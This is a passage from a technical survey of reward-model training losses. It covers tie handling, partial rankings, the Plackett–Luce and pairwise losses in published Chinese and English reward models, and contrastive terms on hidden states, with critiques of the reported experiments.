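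Dropping a tie discards the information that two responses are about equally good. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for video, observes that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss often gives tied items clearly different scores. A soft label of one half corrects this:

loss = −½ · log σ(Δ) − ½ · log σ(−Δ)

This loss is label smoothing with α = ½, and it is smallest when the two scores are equal. B and C currently differ by 2, so the loss pushes each score towards the other with a gradient of magnitude 0.38.

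Another option is to give ties their own probability. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a constant k greater than 1 makes a clear win harder:

P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + k · exp(rⱼ))

The probability of a tie is one minus the combined probability of the two possible wins. *Reward Lightning* sets k to 5, which gives two equally scored items a two-thirds chance of a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties this way and calls for human-labelled datasets that include them.

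For the Plackett–Luce loss, Lee and colleagues add up the probabilities of all strict orders consistent with the tie. In the example, these are A, B, C, D with probability 14.6% and A, C, B, D with 2.6%. The total is 17.2%, so the loss is 1.76 instead of 1.92. This treats the order of B and C as unknown rather than treating them as equally good. If the list has only two responses and they tie, the probabilities of the two orders add up to 1, so the loss is zero whatever their scores, as if the developer had dropped the pair.

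The sum can also have many terms, because a tie between m responses allows m! orders, or 40,320 for eight responses. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* calls the sum impractical in general for this reason. For rankings of nine or fewer responses, a program can instead work through the 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the eight tied responses, because each softmax denominator depends on which responses have already been placed but not on their order. A tie for last place needs no sum, because the probabilities of all possible orders of those responses add up to 1.

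*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a model that treats ties as evidence of similar quality. At each step, the labeller can choose a single response or a tied group. A group's strength is the geometric mean of its members' strengths, multiplied by a parameter that reflects how common ties of that size are. With nine responses, the first choice has 45 options if at most two can tie and 511 if any number can.

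### Partial rankings

A labeller can also give only part of a ranking. If they skip a response, the Plackett–Luce loss can use the rest as a shorter ranking, because the model's formula is the same for any subset, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) notes. If they pick only the best response, the developer can use the one-against-the-rest loss or pair the winner with each loser, as *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) does.

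Asking for both the best and the worst response provides much more information. With four responses, the two answers settle five of the six pairs, as *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) points out. With nine responses, they settle 15 of 36. We can reuse the previous section's calculation for equally good responses, summing over all orders consistent with the answers.

| Label | Value in single comparisons, 4 responses | Value in single comparisons, 9 responses |
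|---|---|---|
| Best only | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Best and worst | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Full ranking | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Naming the best and worst of four responses is worth about 93% of a full ranking and spares the labeller from comparing the middle two. With nine responses, the figure falls to 69%.

Splitting these labels into pairs introduces a small bias. If the scores in the example are correct and labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model, they would prefer A to C 73% of the time. But in about 45% of rankings, A and C are both in the middle, so a best-and-worst label doesn't compare them. The missing comparisons are disproportionately ones where A and C are close, so A wins 76% of those that remain. More labels would not remove this bias. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* warns that using every pair from a partial ranking can give wrong estimates even with unlimited data. *Data-driven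 Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) addresses the problem by choosing and weighting the pairs according to the form of each partial ranking. Summing over all the orders consistent with a label also avoids the bias, and with four responses there are only two.

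## Ranking losses in published Chinese and English reward models

Most published reward models use the pairwise loss, including some whose training data contain longer rankings. Starling-RM, from Berkeley, and LatentRM, from Peking University and Tencent, use the Plackett–Luce loss instead.

"Chinese reward model" can mean a model from a Chinese institution or a model trained on Chinese text. LatentRM comes from Chinese institutions but was trained on English datasets. CheemsRM and one of Fudan University's two early models were trained on responses in Chinese. The reports on all these models are in English. Papers written in Chinese use 奖励模型 for reward model, 对比学习 for contrastive learning and 排序损失 for ranking loss.

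### Starling-RM

Starling-RM-7B dates from November 2023. Zhu, Frick and colleagues built it from Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta language model, according to its model card, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*. They trained it on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Each ranking implies 21 pairs, but the group used the "K-wise maximum likelihood estimator", Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's name for the Plackett–Luce loss. The group later released a larger version, Starling-RM-34B, also trained on Nectar.

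The variance calculation in the theory section implies that, for seven equally good responses, splitting each ranking into pairs would require about 12% more rankings to reach the same precision. The model card reports no accuracy and no pairwise model trained on the same data, so it provides no test of this estimate.

Starling-RM was trained on GPT-4's labels, so it learned GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. According to its model card, it is likely biased towards longer responses and certain formats. A whole-ranking loss cannot correct this bias, because if GPT-4 consistently ranks long answers too high, training on more of its rankings only reinforces the error.

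### LatentRM

LatentRM (July 2026) generates written reasoning before scoring responses. Lee and colleagues start with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. One copy, the generator, receives a prompt and all its responses, writes a list of criteria, evaluates each response and gives it a mark from 0 to 10. The other copy, the scorer, receives the same text followed by the generator's reasoning. A linear layer converts the scorer's hidden state just before each written mark into that response's score, so the final score can differ from the mark.

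The scorer learns from the labelled ranking through the Plackett–Luce loss. Gradients cannot pass through sampled text, so the generator learns by reinforcement learning. It writes eight pieces of reasoning for each prompt, and each one earns a reward equal to the log probability that the scorer then gives to the labelled ranking, minus the average over all eight. For example, if one piece of reasoning leads to a Plackett–Luce loss of 1.5 and the average loss is 1.9, its reward is +0.4. With z for the reasoning, y for the ranking and x for the prompt with its responses, the two copies together maximize

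E[ log p(y | x, z) ], averaged over the reasoning z that the generator writes

By Jensen's inequality, this is at most log p(y | x), the log of the ranking's probability averaged over all possible reasoning. Raising it therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity Lee and colleagues actually want to maximize.

The training set has 43,201 prompts. About 35% come from UltraFeedback, with four responses each, and another 35% are mathematics problems with two to eight responses each. The remaining 30% have only two responses, for which the Plackett–Luce and pairwise losses are identical. An AI model produced the UltraFeedback labels, so not all the labels are human. Before training, Lee and colleagues discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could predict most easily from surface features of the text, because such examples might teach the reward model to rely on those features.

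Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, measures how well each model's ranking matched the labels. LatentRM reached 0.712 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.673 for a plain scalar reward model. Ignoring ties, LatentRM put about 86% of pairs in the right order and the scalar model about 84%. The gain was largest for science and code (0.712 against 0.600) and small for general conversation (0.662 against 0.649). LatentRM did worse than the scalar model on safety prompts (0.850 against 0.929).

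These results do not show that a whole-ranking loss helps, because the scalar model also used the Plackett–Luce loss. Unlike LatentRM, the scalar model writes no reasoning and scores each response without seeing the others, and either difference could explain the gain. Another baseline, which reached 0.706, has a generator and a scorer like LatentRM's and also uses the Plackett–Luce loss, but it rewards the generator for putting its own marks in the right order. With only one training run per method, a gap of 0.006 could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues report no version trained on pairs, so the effect of the loss cannot be isolated.

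LatentRM also outperformed the scalar model on new kinds of data. Its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with the scalar model's 75.7%, on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors without being influenced by style. When Lee and colleagues trained a language model against each reward model for 100 steps, the one trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons scored by a judge model, after a correction for length.

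*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses the Plackett–Luce loss in a much simpler reward model. The model represents each response by a vector based on a rubric and fits a linear function of that vector to the rankings. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao analyse a similar setting with fixed features, so their variance result should apply better here than to a fully trained network.

### Nemotron-Cascade and Skywork-Reward-V2

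NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-Cascade language models partly against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model uses the ordinary pairwise loss, though *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as comparing two responses "in a contrastive manner". The training data contain 82,000 pairs, including 46,000 from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The researchers dropped about a tenth of the HelpSteer3 pairs because labellers had rated the two responses as similar.

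They also generated pairs in which a stronger language model wrote the rejected response and a weaker one wrote the preferred response. To get a poor answer from the stronger model, they gave it a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Without this step, they say, the pairs would have been too easy to tell apart. Because the data already contains hard negatives, the method needs no softmax to emphasize them. Asking strong models for answers with subtle errors did not work.

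The reward model scored 95.15% on RewardBench, a test set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter version trained with the same loss scored 91.98%. The team also trained a version starting from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team already trained on about 15 million preferences. This version led early in training but finished at 94.08%, slightly behind the one that didn't start from WorldPM. Wang and colleagues caution that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score does not necessarily produce the best language model.

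*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss with far more data. Its eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators checked a small part of the data, using search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more of it, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and reward models helped to filter the rest. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%, less than even Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter version. Better data can evidently improve a reward model by several points without any change in the loss.

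### CodeScaler

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score computer programs, using training pairs that come from software tests instead of human labels. The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems and kept the programs it wrote during training. They labeled programs that passed every test as positives and those that failed any test as negatives, then added programs written for other problems as further negatives. These borrowed negatives supplement real failures on the same problem and may stop the reward model from rewarding good code that solves the wrong problem.

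The 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler scored 84.1% on RM-Bench, against 81.4% for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size. Training with CodeScaler as the reward raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on four programming benchmarks from 25.0% to 38.6%, compared with 37.0% when the reward came from running the tests.

The researchers tried a looser cut-off, counting a program as a positive if it passed more than 70% of the tests. The average score fell from 38.6% to 37.9%, which they attribute to hidden errors in the partly correct programs. The score on one benchmark, MBPP, fell from 75.9% to 71.1%, but the scores on CodeContests and CodeForces rose. The looser cut-off still only divides programs into good and bad, so the experiment does not show whether ranking them by the share of tests passed would help.

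### Variations on the pairwise loss

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) calls its loss "listwise", but the formula contains only pairs. The reward model learned from six responses to each mathematics problem. If k of them are positive and 6 − k are negative, the loss is

loss = −[1 / (k(6 − k))] · Σ log σ( r(positive) − r(negative) )

where the sum runs over every pair of one positive and one negative. Training processes all six responses together, which the report says made it more efficient and more effective. This is InstructGPT's grouping without any order among the positives or among the negatives. In the running example, suppose A and B are positive and C and D are negative. The loss averages four pairs and comes to 0.15. The model's one mistake, scoring B above A, has no effect on it.

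Other developers change how much each pair counts. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adapts the focal loss, which researchers in image recognition use to give difficult examples more weight. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses the form

loss = −w · (1 − p)^γ · log p, with p = σ(Δ/τ)

where Δ is again the score difference, τ is a temperature, and w is larger for stronger preferences. The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the loss on pairs that the model already gets right. With γ = 2, τ = 1 and equal values of w, the pair A and B would account for 93% of the total loss in the running example, compared with 59% under the ordinary pairwise loss. A focal loss therefore emphasizes hard negatives, much as a softmax does, without needing a ranking. It also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs.

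*InternLM2 Technical Report* adds a penalty to each score r,

penalty = −( log(r + 5) + log(5 − r) )

which grows without limit as r approaches 5 or −5, and so keeps scores between those values. Unlike the preference loss, this penalty depends on where the scores are centred. In the running example, it would be smallest if all four scores fell by 0.5, which would centre them on zero and leave every predicted preference the same. This still doesn't make the scores an absolute measure of quality, because the penalty would also pull the scores of four excellent responses to another prompt towards zero.

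### Reward models trained on Chinese text

In July 2023, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* introduced one reward model for English and one for Chinese. The English model started from Meta's LLaMA-7B and was trained on 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, 118,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. The Chinese model started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on Chinese text. The Fudan researchers hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs for it and used 30,000 of them for training. Both models used the pairwise loss plus a language-modelling loss, which trains the network to predict the text of the preferred response.

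The Chinese model was more accurate than the English one, but they were tested on different data. The researchers explain that one response was clearly better in most of the Chinese pairs, while the responses in many English pairs were close in quality. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a Chinese company's language models, shows how much this can affect accuracy. Its reward model used the same loss as InstructGPT, and its accuracy rose from 54.5% on pairs with the smallest gap in score to 81.5% on pairs with the largest. The difference between the two Fudan models is therefore not evidence that the loss works better in Chinese.

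The Fudan researchers also examined the test pairs on which their models disagreed most with people. The Chinese model tended to prefer longer answers that contained invented facts. For a question about the gymnast Zou Kai, for example, it gave a much higher score to a longer answer with a false biography. The English model tended to penalize honest answers that admitted a lack of information. Accuracy also did not fully predict how useful a model would be. The models were about as accurate after 200 of 1,000 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step model.

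In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu built a larger Chinese dataset with about five responses per prompt. Human annotators labelled the responses to 3,260 prompts, comparing three responses at a time. Five such triples can cover all ten pairs among five responses, so several people can share the work on one ranking. When their judgements formed a cycle, an algorithm merged the responses involved into a tie. GPT-4o labelled the responses to 27,861 prompts by comparing every pair, and a reward model trained on the human labels filtered out contradictory results.

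The resulting model, CheemsRM, is trained with the pairwise loss. The training program puts a prompt's responses in one batch if they fit. If they don't, it moves the extra responses to the next batch and loses some of the pairs, but it never processes a response twice. Wen and colleagues also add the average squared score to the loss, a penalty they take from *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024). Like InternLM2's penalty, it pulls scores towards zero.

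On the team's own Chinese benchmark, CheemsRM ordered 85.7% of pairs correctly for prompts from public datasets and 83.2% for prompts from real users. The best existing reward model scored 75.4% and 74.8%. CheemsRM ordered every pair correctly for 50.8% of the public prompts. Each public prompt has about seven untied pairs, so this figure would be only about 35% if errors were independent. The errors evidently cluster in particular prompts, as expected when pairs share responses.

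A model trained only on the human labels scored 0.647 overall (the average of pair accuracy and the share of prompts with every pair right). A model trained on GPT-4o's labels for more than eight times as many prompts scored 0.549, or 0.634 after filtering. The benchmark may favour the human labels somewhat, because annotators labelled it by the same procedure.

Training on Chinese data did not guarantee better results on Chinese prompts. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on existing datasets, each starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and tested them on the public prompts.

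| Training dataset | Language | Accuracy on Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | English | 76.8% |
| HH-RLHF | English | 75.3% |
| Huozi | Chinese | 72.8% |
| Nectar | English | 71.6% |
| HH-RLHF-cn | Chinese | 70.4% |
| Zhihu | Chinese | 46.3% |

The starting model already handled both languages, which probably helped the English preferences carry over. The Nectar figure reflects data quality, not Starling-RM's loss. *COIG-P* (2025) also reports problems with data from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Training a language model on a small Zhihu preference dataset lowered its average benchmark score from 4.96 to 4.75.

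### The models compared

In this table, "history" marks models from before 2025.

| Model | Date | Language of data | Responses per prompt | Loss | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, English (history) | July 2023 | English | 2 | Pairwise plus language modelling | Less accurate than the Chinese model |
| Fudan, Chinese (history) | July 2023 | Chinese | 2 | Pairwise plus language modelling | More accurate than the English model |
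| Starling-RM-7B (history) | November 2023 | English | 7 | Plackett–Luce | No accuracy on its model card |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (history) | March 2024 | Chinese and English | 2 | Focal pairwise plus score penalty | 90.2% on RewardBench |
| Qwen2.5-Math reward model (history) | September 2024 | Chinese and English | 6 | Pairwise, grouped by prompt | Grouping made training more effective |
| CheemsRM | February 2025 | Chinese | About 5 | Pairwise, grouped by prompt, plus score penalty | 85.7% and 83.2% on its Chinese benchmark |
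| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | July 2025 | Mostly English | 2 | Pairwise | 93.7% on RewardBench |
| Nemotron-Cascade reward model | December 2025 | Mostly English | 2 | Pairwise | 95.15% on RewardBench |
| CodeScaler-8B | February 2026 | Program code | Several, paired by test results | Pairwise | 84.1% on RM-Bench |
| LatentRM | July 2026 | English | 2 to 8 | Plackett–Luce | Kendall's τ of 0.712; 82.8% on RM-Bench |

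The two RM-Bench scores come closest to a comparison of the losses, but CodeScaler has twice as many parameters as LatentRM's scorer, was trained on different data, and does not generate reasoning.

### Why developers keep using pairs

The simplest reason for using a pairwise loss is that most public preference data come as pairs. Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public sources of such pairs. On these data, the Plackett–Luce loss is the same as the pairwise loss. They considered having annotators score each response separately, which had worked better elsewhere, but judged it impractical to hold human and language-model annotators to the same standard.

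Wen and colleagues had rankings of several responses per prompt, but they chose the pairwise loss because those rankings were only partial orders. A pairwise loss can use whichever pairs the annotators ordered, without the sum over complete orders that the Plackett–Luce loss needs for a partial order.

Liu and colleagues also cite results from several teams that modified the loss of an earlier Skywork reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 27B. All those variants had a lower average score than the original on newer benchmarks, though one of the closest, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 71.0% against the original's 71.2%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence covers only one series of models. The best earlier open model in their comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, comes from work they cite for its improved loss function, although the model's size may explain its lead. *Skywork-Reward*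 (2024), the report on the first version, reports tests of five alternative losses, including a focal loss, a hinge loss and one with a temperature. All five act on one pair at a time, so the tests don't show how a whole-ranking loss would perform.

Some developers see problems with the pairwise loss but have not adopted ranking losses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, object that Bradley–Terry scores mean little outside a single prompt and come with no explanation. They instead train reward models to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy, using yes-or-no labels extracted from written human feedback. They report that these models outperform a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. But the written feedback contains more information than a bare preference, so the improvement doesn't come from the loss alone.

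*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) relies on pairs even more heavily. It criticizes the usual practice of learning from comparisons and then scoring each response separately, and uses comparisons in both the reward model and a modified version of PPO.

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University and Meituan, a language model reads both responses and names the better one, A or B, in its first token. The loss applies the sigmoid to the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong labels. That difference can't exceed 1, so the loss never falls below 0.31. When its confidence is low, the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 77.6% when it always answered at once and 83.2% for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model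 of the same size. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than a version that always reasons.

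## Contrastive terms on the reward model's internal representations

The pairwise and whole-ranking losses act only on the scores, so the network can arrange its hidden states in any way that produces those scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the Fudan paper that measured label noise in HH-RLHF, also tested a contrastive loss that acts directly on the hidden states. *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method and its results.

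### Overlapping representations

The researchers started with an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF. For each response in the validation set, they took the hidden state from which the model computes the score. They plotted each response as a point using t-SNE, which compresses long vectors into two dimensions. The points for preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. The researchers concluded that the model was missing subtle differences between responses, and turned to contrastive learning to make its representations more distinctive.

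They kept the preference loss and added a second term:

total loss = preference loss + β · contrastive loss

The researchers made the positive pairs with dropout, which sets a random share of the network's activations to zero. Passing the same prompt and response through the network twice then gives two slightly different hidden states, h and h′. Chen and colleagues dropped 5% of activations and applied the preference loss to both copies.

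### SimCSE

SimCSE treats the two copies of a response as the positive pair and every other response in the batch as a negative. For response i, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole batch, including i itself. This is InfoNCE applied to hidden states.

Suppose a batch contains only the four responses of the running example, and A's first copy has similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 to the second copies of A, B, C and D. With τ = 0.1, the softmax gives A's second copy a probability of 0.61, so the loss is 0.50. B receives 94% of the push away from A because it is the most similar of the three negatives, regardless of how the labeller ranked the responses.

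### SwAV

SwAV comes from image recognition and uses clusters instead of direct comparisons between responses. The network learns K vectors c₁, …, c_K, called prototypes, each of which represents a cluster. A softmax measures how well a hidden state fits cluster k:

p(k) = exp(h · cₖ/τ) / Σₘ exp(h · cₘ/τ)

Each copy also receives a target assignment to the clusters, q for h and q′ for h′. The loss swaps the targets, so that each copy has to predict the other's assignment:

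loss = −Σₖ q′(k) · log p(k) − Σₖ q(k) · log p′(k)

The original SwAV method chooses the targets so that each batch spreads evenly over the clusters. Without this rule, the network could lower the loss by putting every response in the same cluster. Unlike SimCSE, SwAV does not penalize the network for placing two different responses close together if they share a cluster.

### Single responses and differences

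Both methods can also work on the difference between the two responses in a preference pair, d = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ is the hidden state of the preferred response and h⁻ that of the rejected one. Since the score is w · h + b, the score difference is

Δ = w · d

and the preference loss depends on the hidden states only through this number. Dropout gives two copies of d, which SimCSE or SwAV then treats as it would treat two copies of a response. This makes four variants in all: SimCSE, SimCSE-diff, SwAV and SwAV-diff.

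### Effects on accuracy

Chen and colleagues used Llama 2 7B for every experiment. They tested the reward models on the two kinds of data used for training, HH-RLHF and human comparisons of summaries, and on two datasets not used for training, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Stanford's SHP. The table shows preference accuracy.

| Test data | Ordinary | SwAV | SwAV-diff | SimCSE | SimCSE-diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
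| HH-RLHF | 73.69% | 74.09% | 73.59% | 74.58% | 73.77% |
| Summaries | 73.22% | 73.75% | 73.13% | 73.48% | 73.40% |
| WebGPT | 60.21% | 62.77% | 62.10% | 60.35% | 62.10% |
| SHP | 52.05% | 53.11% | 53.51% | 53.69% | 54.34% |
| Mean | 64.79% | 65.93% | 65.58% | 65.53% | 65.90% |

On familiar data, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.10 points to a gain of 0.89. The gains on unfamiliar data were mostly larger, reaching 2.56 points for SwAV on WebGPT, and Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of better generalization. However, accuracy on SHP never rose much above the 50% expected from guessing.

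### Effects on the trained language model

The researchers then trained a language model with PPO against each reward model, without the usual penalty for moving away from the supervised model. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of ordinary PPO on 100 prompts per task. On a sample of 200 responses, GPT-4 agreed with two members of the team 91% of the time.

| Reward model | Harmlessness (win/tie/loss) | Helpfulness (win/tie/loss) | Summaries (win/tie/loss) |
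|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 9 / 86 / 5 | 26 / 57 / 17 | 55 / 11 / 34 |
| SwAV-diff | 12 / 82 / 6 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 62 / 5 / 33 |
| SimCSE | 66 / 27 / 7 | 35 / 44 / 21 | 50 / 7 / 43 |
| SimCSE-diff | 23 / 67 / 10 | 29 / 51 / 20 | 46 / 12 / 42 |

SimCSE's 66 wins and 7 losses on harmlessness are far too lopsided to be chance. Chance could easily explain its 50 wins and 43 losses on summaries, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

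All twelve comparisons favour the contrastive reward models, but the results are not independent because they all use ordinary PPO as the baseline. A poor baseline run on one task would make all four variants look better on that task. One of the paper's examples raises this possibility. The prompt is a post about a bridesmaid stranded in Memphis, but the ordinary PPO model's summary describes somebody's dating life. Either the paper printed the wrong text or the baseline had a serious problem.

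The harmlessness result may also reflect better-worded refusals. In one example, a parent asks for more words to call a child who is "dull". Neither model gives a harmful answer, but the ordinary model replies that it is an AI and can't understand the question, while the SimCSE model explains why it won't help and encourages the parent to support the child. Against the supervised model, the four variants performed much more alike, each with 67 to 76 wins on harmlessness.

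On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the contrastive versions averaged between 6.02 and 6.53, compared with 5.82 for ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, which uses difficult user questions, they had win rates of 54.1% to 56.8% against ordinary PPO. Their Arena-Hard answers were also 7% to 17% longer, which the judge may have favored.

The best variant depends on the test. SwAV has the highest mean accuracy, SwAV-diff has the most wins on summaries, SimCSE has the most wins on harmlessness, and SimCSE-diff has the highest MT-Bench score. If separating the hidden states were the main cause of the improvement, the order would probably be more consistent across tests.

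### A loss that ignores the label

SimCSE on single responses does not use the preference label, so swapping "preferred" and "rejected" in every pair would leave the contrastive loss unchanged. The loss pushes A away from B, but it also pushes A away from equally good responses to other prompts. It also does not determine the direction of the push, and if the hidden state moves at right angles to the reward head's weight vector w, the score does not change.

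The label determines the sign of the difference d, but this gives the contrastive loss little information about which response is better. The January 2024 report uses both d and −d for each pair, so swapping a pair's label does not change the loss. Chen and colleagues use only d, so swapping a single label changes the SimCSE loss. Swapping every label still does not, because −d₁ and −d₂ have the same cosine similarity as d₁ and d₂.

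Applying SimCSE to differences works slightly against the preference loss. The preference loss falls as w · d grows, so it pushes every difference d towards the direction of w, while SimCSE pushes the differences of separate pairs apart. The conflict is mild with thousands of dimensions. If every d has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with w, and their components perpendicular to w are orthogonal to one another, any two differences have a similarity of 0.01.

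The contrastive term could still help as a regularizer by limiting overfitting. It trains the network to represent a response similarly whichever activations dropout removes, so the score may rely less on a few fragile features. It also discourages the network from giving many responses nearly the same representation, which may preserve information that the preference loss alone would discard.

### Does the overlap matter?

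Overlap between preferred and rejected responses in a plot that combines many prompts isn't necessarily a fault, because even a perfectly accurate reward model could show heavy overlap. Suppose a model gives the preferred and rejected responses scores of 5 and 4 on one prompt, and −3 and −4 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. The pairwise loss allows this because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss.

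A t-SNE plot is also a poor way to measure separation. The method is designed to keep near neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve larger distances or show the direction w that determines the score. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, so they may appear close together even when their scores differ greatly. The plot also depends on the settings and the random starting point, and the Fudan researchers give no numerical measure of the overlap.

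*CLIPO* (2026), which adds a contrastive loss to the training of the language model itself, also presents t-SNE plots, in which solutions to mathematics problems form clear clusters after training. The loss pulls good solutions together and pushes worse ones away, so these clusters mainly show that training lowered the loss.

Researchers can measure the hidden states more directly, without losing information by compressing the vectors into two dimensions. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) measures cosine similarity at five layers of Llama 3 8B for 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses, and compares pairs with the same label to pairs with different labels.

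*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that the distance between two responses' hidden states correlates with the difference between their scores in every reward model it tests. This suggests that hidden states already reflect preferences without a special term, although some correlation is almost inevitable because the score difference can never exceed the distance multiplied by the length of w.

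### When two responses are too close

There is a better argument for separating hidden states, based on the gradient of the pairwise loss. Its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (h⁺ − h⁻), which has the size

(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The first factor measures how wrong the model is about the pair. For A and B in the running example, it is 0.73. The gradient has size 0.73 if their hidden states are 1 apart and 7.3 if they are 10 apart, even though the model makes the same mistake in both cases. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and shows that a similar bound holds for the rest of the network if its gradients vary smoothly.

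They also measured this effect and found that, among pairs with nearly equal score differences, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between their hidden states. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs consist of a correct program and an almost identical one with a decisive error, so the model learns least from the pairs that are hardest for it to distinguish.

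The distance that matters here is between two responses to the same prompt, which a plot of all the responses together doesn't show. SimCSE may increase this distance, but Xie and colleagues correct for it without a contrastive term. Their method, NormBT, gives each pair a weight:

loss = −( μ / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ ) · log σ(Δ)

where μ is a running average of the distances. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by moving the hidden states further apart. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two small language models and two training datasets of 80,000 pairs.

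| Starting model and data | Average, pairwise | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, pairwise | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25% | 73.57% | 75.41% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24% | 76.96% | 71.70% | 76.93% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63% | 80.12% | 77.46% | 80.71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.31% | 81.48% | 67.05% | 74.60% |

The gains are largest on reasoning, as the analysis predicts. The choice of distance also matters. When Xie and colleagues based the weight on cosine similarity instead, the average for the first row fell to 71.88%, below the average with the ordinary loss. SimCSE uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it may not increase the distance that affects the gradient.

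NormBT gives more weight to pairs of responses with close hidden states, which risks amplifying label noise. The responses in such a pair may differ by one decisive error, or they may be about equally good, in which case the label is close to random. Xie and colleagues assume well-curated data, in which close pairs are mostly hard but correctly labelled. They don't compare NormBT with SimCSE or SwAV.

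### The missing controls

When Chen and colleagues added the contrastive term, they also made two changes that could each affect accuracy. They computed the preference loss on two noisy copies of every response, and they cut the batch size from 32 to 16. With the smaller batch, the reward model made twice as many updates in its single pass through the data, at the same learning rate.

A simple control would keep the dropout copies and the smaller batch but set β to zero. Neither Fudan paper reports this control or repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is impossible to tell how much of a gain of about one point comes from the contrastive term.

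The 2024 paper's appendix gives some reason to suspect the other changes. The researchers set β to 1 for SimCSE, 0.1 for SwAV and 0.5 for SwAV-diff, then varied the settings for SwAV on HH-RLHF.

| Prototypes | β | Dropout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 5% | 74.09% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 5% | 74.09% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5% | 72.43% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5% | 73.59% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5% | 72.33% |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 73.59% |
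| 20,000 | 0.1 | 5% | 72.94% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 10% | 73.34% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 30% | 59.86% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 50% | 48.94% |

Cutting β to a tenth left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, which would be surprising if the contrastive term produced the gain, but the dropout rate had a very large effect. Changing the number of prototypes moved accuracy by up to 1.76 points with no clear pattern, more than four times SwAV's reported gain of 0.40 points on this dataset.

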